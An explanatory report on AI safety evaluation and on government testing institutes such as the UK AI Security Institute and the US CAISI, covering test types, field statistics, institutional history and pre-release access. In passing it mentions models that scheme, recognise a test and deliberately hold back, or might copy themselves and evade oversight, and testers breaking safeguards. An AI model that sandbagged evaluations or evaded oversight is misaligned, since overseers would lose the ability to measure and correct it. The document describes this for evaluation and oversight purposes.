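# AI safety evaluation as a young science, and the government institutes that help to build it

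## AI safety as a young field and what its evaluators test

AI safety is the field of research and practice aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The harm may come from people misusing a system, from plain errors, or from a system acting against its developers' intentions. Most current work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

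People in the field do different jobs. Alignment researchers try to build models that pursue what their developers and users intend. Governance specialists work on the laws, company policies and international agreements under which firms train and release models. Evaluators have the narrower task of finding out by experiment what a given model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. Engineers repair the model and officials decide whether a company may sell it, and both need the evaluators' results.

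### The kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not it would normally do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest of the government bodies that do this work. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a suite of more than 80 automated tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems, the hardest of which require roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. Specialists then probe the model by hand, because the automated tests often miss the upper limit of its ability.

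A propensity evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a certain way when it has the choice, which a test of its abilities does not show. AISI built an evaluation of this kind with other parts of the British government. AISI staff wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded and repeated the requests to make a large set, then put them to a range of models. A language model sorted each reply into substantial help, unsubstantial help or refusal. A high share of replies that give substantial help suggests a high propensity to assist criminals. AISI concedes that the test covers only single text requests, so it does not show how much help a criminal could get over a long conversation.

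A safeguard evaluation tests the measures meant to stop harmful use of a model, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, or account bans. The tester plays the attacker and records how much skill, time and money it takes to get forbidden help. Safeguard evaluations can overlap with propensity evaluations. For example, AISI's test of criminal requests also measures how well the developers trained their models to refuse.

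Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it, and it can include any of the tests above. A developer can fix a fault more cheaply at that stage, but the tester cannot yet observe how millions of people will use the product.

Confusing these tests leads to bad conclusions. A model's refusal to write malicious code is evidence about its propensity and safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model could write the code. A model that scores alarmingly high on a capability test may still do little damage if its safeguards are good.

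### From cleaning robots to dangerous capabilities

Much of the field's technical agenda goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016), which turned a speculative worry about powerful machines into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had penalised breakage, or earn its reward for a tidy room by covering up the mess. The paper also covered how to supervise a system when people cannot check its work often, how to let it explore without disaster, and how to keep its behaviour sound in conditions unlike those it was trained in. These problems concerned accidents and design, as general-purpose models whose abilities might interest a security service did not yet exist.

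Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have, so that officials would depend less on companies for information.

Evaluators turned to dangerous capabilities in 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, it also reported that an outside group at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The group found it ineffective at this. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed testing whether a model has the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe and, separately, whether it is inclined to use them for harm. Many evaluators still follow this programme. AISI launched in November.

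### The size of the field

The size of the field depends on how one defines safety research. In the most careful recent count of papers, *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Silva counts as safety only research that aligns, interprets or secures highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and classifies work on the reliability of narrower systems and most work on discrimination separately. The exact numbers are uncertain because a second model often classified borderline papers differently, but these differences are far too small to explain the rise.

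Most of the 2,182 safety papers concern interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red-teaming (deliberate attacks that look for weaknesses) or training methods for alignment. Only 11 are about dangerous-capability evaluations, but the count covers only conference papers, and evaluators publish mostly in company documents, institute reports and blog posts. Very little of their work on dangerous capabilities has therefore gone through peer review at the main conferences, which affects how far readers should trust it.

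The balance between safety and ethics papers also depends on how they are classified. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses hand-made lists of safety and ethics keywords to collect 6,442 papers, of which 44.6% are purely safety, 45.9% purely ethics and the rest mixed. Silva's corpus has nearly two ethics papers for every safety paper. The collections differ, so the comparison is not clean, but keywords will also catch papers that a definition based on catastrophe excludes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes in its safety set papers from listed organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and AISI, so a paper can count as safety research because of who wrote it.

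Headcounts are rougher. A count of staff at some 115 organisations known for AI safety work gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, a little over half of them in technical research, compared with perhaps 400 in 2022. This count misses academics who work on AI safety without calling it that, as well as many Chinese groups, and it includes some staff at broad policy institutes who work on other things. For the AI companies, there is little better than Olson's (2026) guess in the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making the technology safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

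Nobody seems to have a reliable total for AI safety funding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists funding for "resilience", the capacity of society to withstand harm from AI. Its entries include a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to a set of causes that includes technical work on resilience, and a round of AISI seed grants worth up to £4 million in total. Adding these together would produce a meaningless number because the pledge is so broad. Private giving is also hard to total. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors, the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave away around $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, but some of its AI safety grants are not public. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

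### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams test a model first and have the most access to it. They can test it half-trained, inspect its internals and switch off its safeguards. But they work for the firm that wants to release it, and they report their tests poorly. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a developer and an outside party had both published results, and checked whether each had given the basic settings another tester would need to repeat the work. The outside parties had given 16.6% of those settings and the developers none.

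Among the non-profits, METR focuses on how long and complex a task a model can finish by itself. It grew out of the group that tested GPT-4. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people who oversee it. Organisations like these can specialise, publish their methods and criticise a developer in public. But they are small (in 2025 METR had about 30 staff and Apollo about 20), and they can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

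Commercial testers include Irregular, which specialises in cyber attacks, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies and also runs its own tests. These firms can hire quickly and build expensive test environments to order. Their weakness is that their income often comes from the companies whose models they judge.

Universities have more freedom to choose their questions, and time to study the methods themselves, but they lack access and computing power. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of HELM, Stanford's broad battery of tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though two companies had waived theirs, and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones.

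Government institutes can use information that others are not allowed to see. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to decide which attacks would matter, and it can take its findings straight to the officials who need them. This access means that some of its work must stay secret. AISI leaves its work on dual-use science, meaning research with both beneficial and dangerous applications, out of its published agenda and does not disclose all its methods. It describes itself as a technical partner to the companies, and it has less power than a regulator because it can warn a developer about a dangerous capability but cannot forbid the release.

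### What makes the science young

Weidinger and colleagues say an evaluation science should have theories about its subject that yield testable hypotheses, and instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the test. It should also improve those instruments over time. AI evaluation has started to meet each of these requirements but has not fully met any of them.

Evaluators agree on little about method. Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* at the US government's testing body, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They say that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether they have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. They also list basic questions that remain open, including how much a score changes with the wording of the prompt,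 what human performance to compare it with, and how well a test before release predicts what happens afterwards. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, quote a journalist's description of AI evaluation as "a tangle of sloppy tests". They attribute the problem to concepts that nobody has clearly defined, and compare this to the way social scientists must define "democracy" before they can score countries on it.

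Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and once the best models approach full marks, it no longer distinguishes between them. Weidinger and colleagues describe a practice in which developers expect their benchmarks to lose much of their usefulness within a few months. A near-perfect score still shows that a model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure, but not how much higher, which is usually what safety evaluators want to know.

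AI evaluators rarely repeat each other's measurements. Reuel and colleagues assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. They also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Most of these are ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics or programming, so the figures describe AI evaluation in general. There is little reason to expect dangerous-capability tests to do better, because evaluators keep many of the tasks secret and outsiders cannot easily rerun them.

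The last difficulty is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it does so under a private contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or want more such assessments, so they have a stake in this conclusion as well as first-hand knowledge of the contracts.

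Drug regulators had to solve some of the same problems. The US Food and Drug Administration is older than the 1938 Act to which Weidinger and colleagues trace it, but that Act added the requirement that manufacturers show a new drug is safe before selling it. Neither the United States nor Britain has a general requirement of this kind for new AI models. An AI model can also go from internal testing to the general public in a day, whereas a drug is tested in the laboratory, then on small groups of volunteers and then on larger ones, with the results at each stage limiting how many people face the risk.

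Vaccines are also monitored more closely than AI systems after release. In the United States, manufacturers and health workers report suspected side effects of vaccines to a national database. Those reports helped to reveal inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination, and the authorities issued a warning and adjusted the dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. The effect was so rare that a trial of realistic size would probably have missed it. An equivalent reporting system barely exists for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

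Copying drug regulators will not close all of the gap. A medicine is a fixed compound with a stated use, whereas a general-purpose model has no stated use, can answer the same question differently twice, and may change when its developer updates it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. AI safeguards must also hold against people who are trying to break them, a problem medicines don't have. Still, measurement in other fields also took time to mature. Early thermometers gave different readings until their makers found a reliable liquid, and calibrating them changed what people understood by temperature. Car safety began with educating drivers and only later extended to the design of the car, and then in Europe to protecting pedestrians as well.

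### Whether "safety" has become too narrow

That last example bears on an argument about the field's scope, since what evaluators count as harm determines what they test. Silva contends that safety has come to mean a short list of catastrophes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control over AI systems. Most developers' safety frameworks, which commit them to act when a model reaches a certain level of danger, set no such level for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. In Silva's view, severity does not explain which harms count as safety problems. Harm to Black communities in health, hiring, speech recognition and language technologies is well documented and cumulative, yet researchers mostly classify it as bias and publish it as ethics.

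Silva's numbers support part of this. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. But the classification put most work on social bias in the ethics class, as Silva acknowledges, and this partly explains why race is nearly absent from the safety class. The vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race is better evidence, because the study coded it separately from the class. Only 3 of these papers describe racial harm in the language of safety, which shows a real separation between two research communities. This separation doesn't mean that the work has dwindled, since ethics papers nearly quadrupled in number over the same six years and kept their share of the conferences.

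A second criticism concerns the kind of effect that evaluators look for. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic, from the second-order effects that follow when people use a system at work or at school for months. Benchmarks measure first-order effects and provide almost no information about second-order ones. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey which found that, by the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. The World Internet Conference includes "potential impacts" in its definition of safety evaluation, and lists slow damage to employment and education alongside catastrophic risks.

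AISI's explanation of how it chooses its subjects serves as a reply. It prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make much worse, and that a government research body is best placed to reduce. By those criteria, AISI should test whether models help with cyber attacks, while bias in a hiring tool may be a matter for an equality regulator or an employment court, which can examine the deployed tool and hear from rejected applicants. AISI's programme is also wider than Silva's short list, with teams working on criminal misuse, manipulation and the resilience of society.

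This is a fair defence of one institute's priorities, but it defends the whole field only if others do the remaining work with enough money and access, which the division of labour does not guarantee. The defence is weakest where a safety measure itself causes harm. Silva cites studies in which filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models less toxic, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. A filter that blocks harmless messages because of their dialect is a faulty safeguard, and an evaluator who already measures how often a filter misses dangerous requests could also measure this fault by sending the same harmless requests in different dialects.

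## The government institutes and how they are set up

Governments decide what their institutes test. Britain's AISI concentrates on severe harms and threats to national security because ministers gave it that task, which they could change. Ministers also set its budget and choose its director, so how far to trust a government institute depends partly on who controls it. The British and American institutes both date from November 2023. Three years later, AISI had about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which had stopped publishing its assessments.

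### What a government has to decide

The first decision in setting up an institute is its mandate. A short list of harms lets a small staff build expertise but leaves gaps in what the institute covers. Some governments also require their institutes to promote the national AI industry. This gives staff a reason to go easy on domestic companies, and outsiders will suspect them of it even if they don't.

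Each choice of home department for an institute involves a trade-off. A technology or trade ministry knows the AI companies but usually wants them to grow. A standards agency is good at measurement but seldom sees intelligence about who might misuse a model. An institute close to the head of government can get a warning heard the same day, but its work is more exposed to politics.

Hiring is harder for these institutes than for most public bodies, because people who can test a frontier model can also get a job building one, at several times a civil servant's salary. AISI deals with this partly by paying a technical allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered the most senior researchers and engineers up to £145,000 a year, more than half of it from the allowance.

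A minister can create an institute by announcement within weeks, but a later minister can rename, move or close it just as quickly. An act of parliament takes much longer, but it can set the institute's duties in law, give it powers over companies and protect its head from dismissal. Britain and the United States both created their institutes without legislation.

Formal independence matters less than a few practical powers. An institute is somewhat independent of ministers if they cannot easily dismiss its head or hold back its findings, and of the companies if it can still do its work after annoying one of them.

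### AISI from taskforce to Cabinet Office

In April 2023 the British government, under Rishi Sunak, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build many products.) Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June, and by September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November Sunak hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, where the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Sunak's AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, led the work on both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile of him, *Henry de Zoete*.

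The whole process took about seven months and needed no new law. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate, a part of a government department with no separate legal existence. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a bill that would make it an arm's-length body, with some formal independence from ministers, but in 2026 it was still an ordinary part of the department.

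Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, which was mostly true, though the emphasis shifted. The 2023 paper that introduced the institute had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test for. The 2025 announcement emphasized weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. It also included a new team on criminal misuse, set up with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

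After its name changed, the AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias but continued to study AI systems that escape human control. Some observers had expected it to stop studying them. When a former intelligence official took over as interim director later that year, MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a step towards security and defence and "away from safety". In mid-2026 the institute still listed alignment among its research areas, along with ways to control a somewhat misaligned model and tests of whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight.

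AISI has had three directors. The first, Oliver Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office and had led the strategy team of the government's COVID taskforce. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists his responsibilities there as "AI opportunities" and AISI, so he oversaw both the promotion and the testing of AI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, who had run AI work at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, replaced him at AISI. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and de Zoete became director. Nate Burnikell, the original taskforce's head of safety, became chief strategy officer.

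Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet the Cabinet Office published that month, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The fact sheet also lists AI strategy and getting the civil service to use AI among the department's new responsibilities, so one department again both promotes and tests AI.

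Moves like this cost money and disrupt staff even when the work continues. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million up front and far more in lost productivity. It also reports a warning from Hogarth, by then AISI's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Such departures would hurt an institute that competes with AI companies for staff.

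AISI's resources have grown steadily. DSIT (2026), the department's last annual report before its abolition, says that by March 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. Policy, operations and strategy staff bring the total headcount higher. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of an AISI manager, describes AISI's growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff". The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives roughly 100 employees, which probably counts only technical staff.

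AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It also has priority access to publicly funded computers that cost more than £1.5 billion, which a comparison of budgets would not include. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a trade association's summary of the autumn 2026 Budget, lists another £120 million for AISI. That is nearly two years of funding at the earlier rate, but techUK does not say how many years it covers.

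### The American institute under three names

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit. The Biden administration put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which also writes voluntary standards. NIST had long experience of measurement and good relations with industry, but it could not compel companies to do anything, and the new institute had little money. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

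In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes its main role as largely unchanged, since it would still evaluate models, write voluntary guidance and serve as industry's contact in government. But its mandate did change. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick as saying that it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

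A tester's findings are harder to trust when it also has the job of helping some of the companies whose models it tests. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found them behind American models in performance, security and cost. The finding may well be right, but CAISI's mandate included helping the American companies with which it compared DeepSeek.

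Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, thinks the narrowing started earlier. At the workshop that launched the institute in November 2023, officials proposed a working group on society and technology, and she asked them to address bias and discrimination in all the working groups. They did not, and the society group later became one on safety and security, as Oduro (2025) recounts in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*. Bias thus became a lower priority at both institutes, and at the American one this happened while a president who had ordered work on it was still in office.

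In autumn 2026, CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported.

The Associated Press investigation *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) found that the US centre received $10 million a year and had no permanent head. The administration had fired one director in April after only days in the job. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

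Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, similarly says that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the White House has been involved since roughly the month of the firing.

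Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press gives no example of this, and also reports hopes that a centre closer to the president would gain prominence and perhaps money.

In October, CAISSI did issue guidance on incidents, and Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark built with the centre under a research agreement from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose. The government chose the subject, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark.

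These releases are compatible with the Associated Press's finding that the government's assessments of particular models stopped appearing, because benchmarks and guidance don't contain such assessments. The testing may well continue, since CNA describes CAISI as part of the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. But outsiders can no longer check the results, so the tests give the public no grounds for confidence in a model.

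AISI and CAISI both moved closer to the head of government in the second half of 2026. Britain made the change through a published fact sheet that put one department in charge, and AISI had a new director a month later. The American change was informal and came while the director's post was vacant, and the public learned of it from unnamed officials. CAISI's closeness to the head of government is therefore harder to judge than AISI's.

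### The other bodies

The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having formed institutes similar to AISI. The similarity is loose, since some of them test models while others mainly fund research or coordinate existing laboratories.

| Body | Start | Known size | Does it test models itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | About 125 staff in 2025, most of them not testers | It has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, and it also hires contractors |
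| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Unclear | Some; it mainly writes guides and testing tools |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Its host, a university centre, began with S$50 million in 2022 | Yes |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | About 30 staff planned at launch | Yes |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Some; much of its money funds outside research |
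| INESIA (France) | January 2025 | No separate staff of any size | Through its member laboratories and agencies |
| AI Safety Institute (India) | January 2025 | Unclear | Mainly through partner universities and institutes |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | An association of existing institutions | Through its members |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Early 2026 | A$29.9 million at launch | Its tasks include testing |
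| Kenya | Joined the Network in 2024 | No separate institute at that time | It has taken part in joint tests |

The EU AI Office is the only regulator in the table. The EU's AI Act lets it demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. The other bodies have no comparable power over developers. But most of the Office's staff work on regulation and industrial policy, so its legal powers do not necessarily make it the best at evaluating models.

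France chose the lightest arrangement. INESIA, its national institute for evaluating and securing AI, brings together the cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, a measurement laboratory and a government data unit without forming a new legal body. This saves money and uses people who already have clearances and equipment, but nobody's main job is to test frontier models for INESIA. The Chinese association has a similar form and lets members such as universities and state laboratories deal with foreign institutes under one name.

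ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a 2026 agreement under which Australia's new institute will exchange staff with AISI, carry out joint research and share what it learns about models' abilities. A latecomer with tens of millions to spend, rather than hundreds of millions, can get further this way than by building everything itself, although it will also adopt some of AISI's judgements about what to measure.

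### The Network

Most of these bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments agreed to form it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them, so the Network does not link the United States and China, the two countries that build most frontier models.

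The United States was the Network's first chair. Kelly's departure left the post vacant, and in July 2025 the members elected Ilott at a meeting alongside a machine-learning conference in Vancouver, as THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reported. In December 2025 they met in San Diego, adopted the present name and made the United Kingdom the Network's coordinator. The new name drops the words "safety" and "institutes". That suited the American member, which had dropped "safety" six months earlier, and members such as Kenya and the EU, which had no body called a safety institute. The name also describes the work better, since the members mostly compare methods of measurement.

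The Network cannot bind its members or compel a developer to do anything. It is useful for its joint exercises, in which several members run the same tests on the same models to see where their results differ, and for the best-practice guidance that results. A joint exercise also lets a small institute contribute something a large one lacks, such as testers who speak Swahili or Korean.

### Whether the state should do the testing

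Sunak argues for a public tester because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A government institute has no model to sell and does not depend on fees from companies that do. AISI's record supports his argument. The New York Times reports that AISI staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and describes them getting a chatbot to give a recipe for making anthrax at home.

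The second advantage is access to classified information. To test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator needs to know which steps are hard, and governments classify much of that information. People with security clearances can check a model's answers against it. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because the model could attack computer networks, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The American centre made a similar contribution to DualChem, adding the government's knowledge of which risks mattered to Scale's expertise in building benchmarks.

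Secrecy has drawbacks, however. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. Another US agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, works more openly. It crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Some AI results are too dangerous to publish in full, but an institute can withhold dangerous instructions and still report that a model gave them.

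Critics also object that a public tester answers to politicians. Events in the United States in 2026 clearly illustrate their concern: a director was fired within days, and assessments stopped without explanation. Nothing comparable has happened in Britain, but AISI is closer to ministers than its reputation suggests. From August 2025 to September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, the areas that the government has set aside for data centres. Her double role gave AISI's findings a direct route to the Prime Minister, but it also meant that a leader of the testing helped to promote the industry.

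De Zoete was a special adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). He is a political insider, but he became AISI's director under a Labour government, so party patronage is unlikely to explain his appointment.

The clearest example of AISI's closeness to ministers is the letter of 30 November 2026 from de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) to Burnham, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times) quotes the letter's judgement, which de Zoete and Burnikell called highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter also said there was no reliable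 evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. On the same day, he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted an international agreement on AI.

AISI had studied loss of control for years, so no minister would need to pressure its scientists to get a letter like that. But the episode does show who decided to publish it. The warning helped Burnham's plans for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. A finding that embarrassed the government, such as one about a model a ministry had just bought, would be a harder test, and AISI has no statute requiring it to publish.

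Mandates also shift with governments, but less than the name changes suggest. AISI and its predecessors have had four names since 2023 and the American body three, yet AISI's research programme stayed largely intact through its renamings. The American centre kept much of its work in 2025, although its new name suggested a break with the past. It lost far more in 2026 through vacancies and the end of published assessments. Budgets, leadership and publications are better signs of an institute's health than whether its name includes the word "safety".

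Both institutes also depend on companies' cooperation, because they test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are offering a new biosecurity initiative, separate from AISI, up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, compared with £165 million in public money for the initiative. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and a laboratory that relies on them may hesitate to criticise the donor.

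Companies that cooperate voluntarily with a government institute can also turn to other evaluators. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for audits by outside firms, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. AISI's position is more secure for now, because the companies value its expertise and the Prime Minister takes its advice. But when Burnham called in November for independent experts to check how developers manage the risks, he could only ask the companies to be transparent and offer them AISI's help.

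## Getting access to a model before its release

No British body has a legal right to see a model before its release. A tester gets what the developer agrees to hand over, and "access" can mean anything from an ordinary user account to a full copy of the model.

### What access can mean

Testers with the least access use the public product through the same website or programming interface as any customer. They can see what an ordinary user would encounter, including whether the safeguards stop common attempts to get around them. But testing at this stage is too late to prevent a harmful release, and the developer may close a tester's account for asking about dangerous subjects such as nerve agents.

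A tester with an early version of the model can do the same work while the developer can still act on the results. But developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so the tester needs to know how much the early version differs from the released one. If the developer improves the model after the test, the results will understate what the released model can do.

Neither of these shows what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. Testing that requires a version with the safeguards switched off. Input and output filters are separate programs, which the developer can easily disable. Refusals come from training, so the developer has to supply a version of the model without that training. Running the same dangerous tasks with and without the safeguards also shows how much they block.

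Recent models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and companies usually show customers only a summary. The raw text helps a tester explain a score. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because a tool broke, or because it recognised the test and held back, and the final answer can look the same in each case. A model may have held back even if its reasoning doesn't mention a test, because the reasoning is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

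Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Some companies let outsiders do this through an interface without giving them the model itself. Fine-tuning shows what a determined group could do with the model after adapting it, for instance by training away its refusals. It can also expose deliberate underperformance, because a model that does far better after very little training may already have had the ability.

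A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Testers who have them can study the model's internal activity, alter it freely and run it on their own computers. Governments have a particular reason to want to run the model themselves, because a developer that hosts it may be able to read the testers' questions, including any that draw on classified information. But a second copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal the model, so companies that keep their weights private rarely share them with testers.

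A tester with full use of a model may still not see the developer's own test results, logs, settings or other internal records. The test results help outsiders judge whether to believe the developer. A tester can use the logs and settings to check whether the developer's published claims follow from its tests, and whether test questions leaked into the training data. Internal records can also show how the developer uses the model before anyone outside has it.

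Testers need time, whatever their level of access. They must learn how to prompt the model and which tools to give it, then repeat tasks that may each run for hours. Specialists then have to read what the model did. Breaking the safeguards can take weeks of trial and error, and afterwards the developer has to repair them and the testers have to check the repair. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. A rushed test tends to make a model look safer than it is, because the testers run out of time before they find what it can do.

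### Agreements without legal force

Companies began to promise governments early access in 2023. In June, Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. A larger group agreed at the Bletchley summit in November that governments could test models before release. But according to Computer Weekly, a House of Commons committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that AISI could not get some developers' models for testing.

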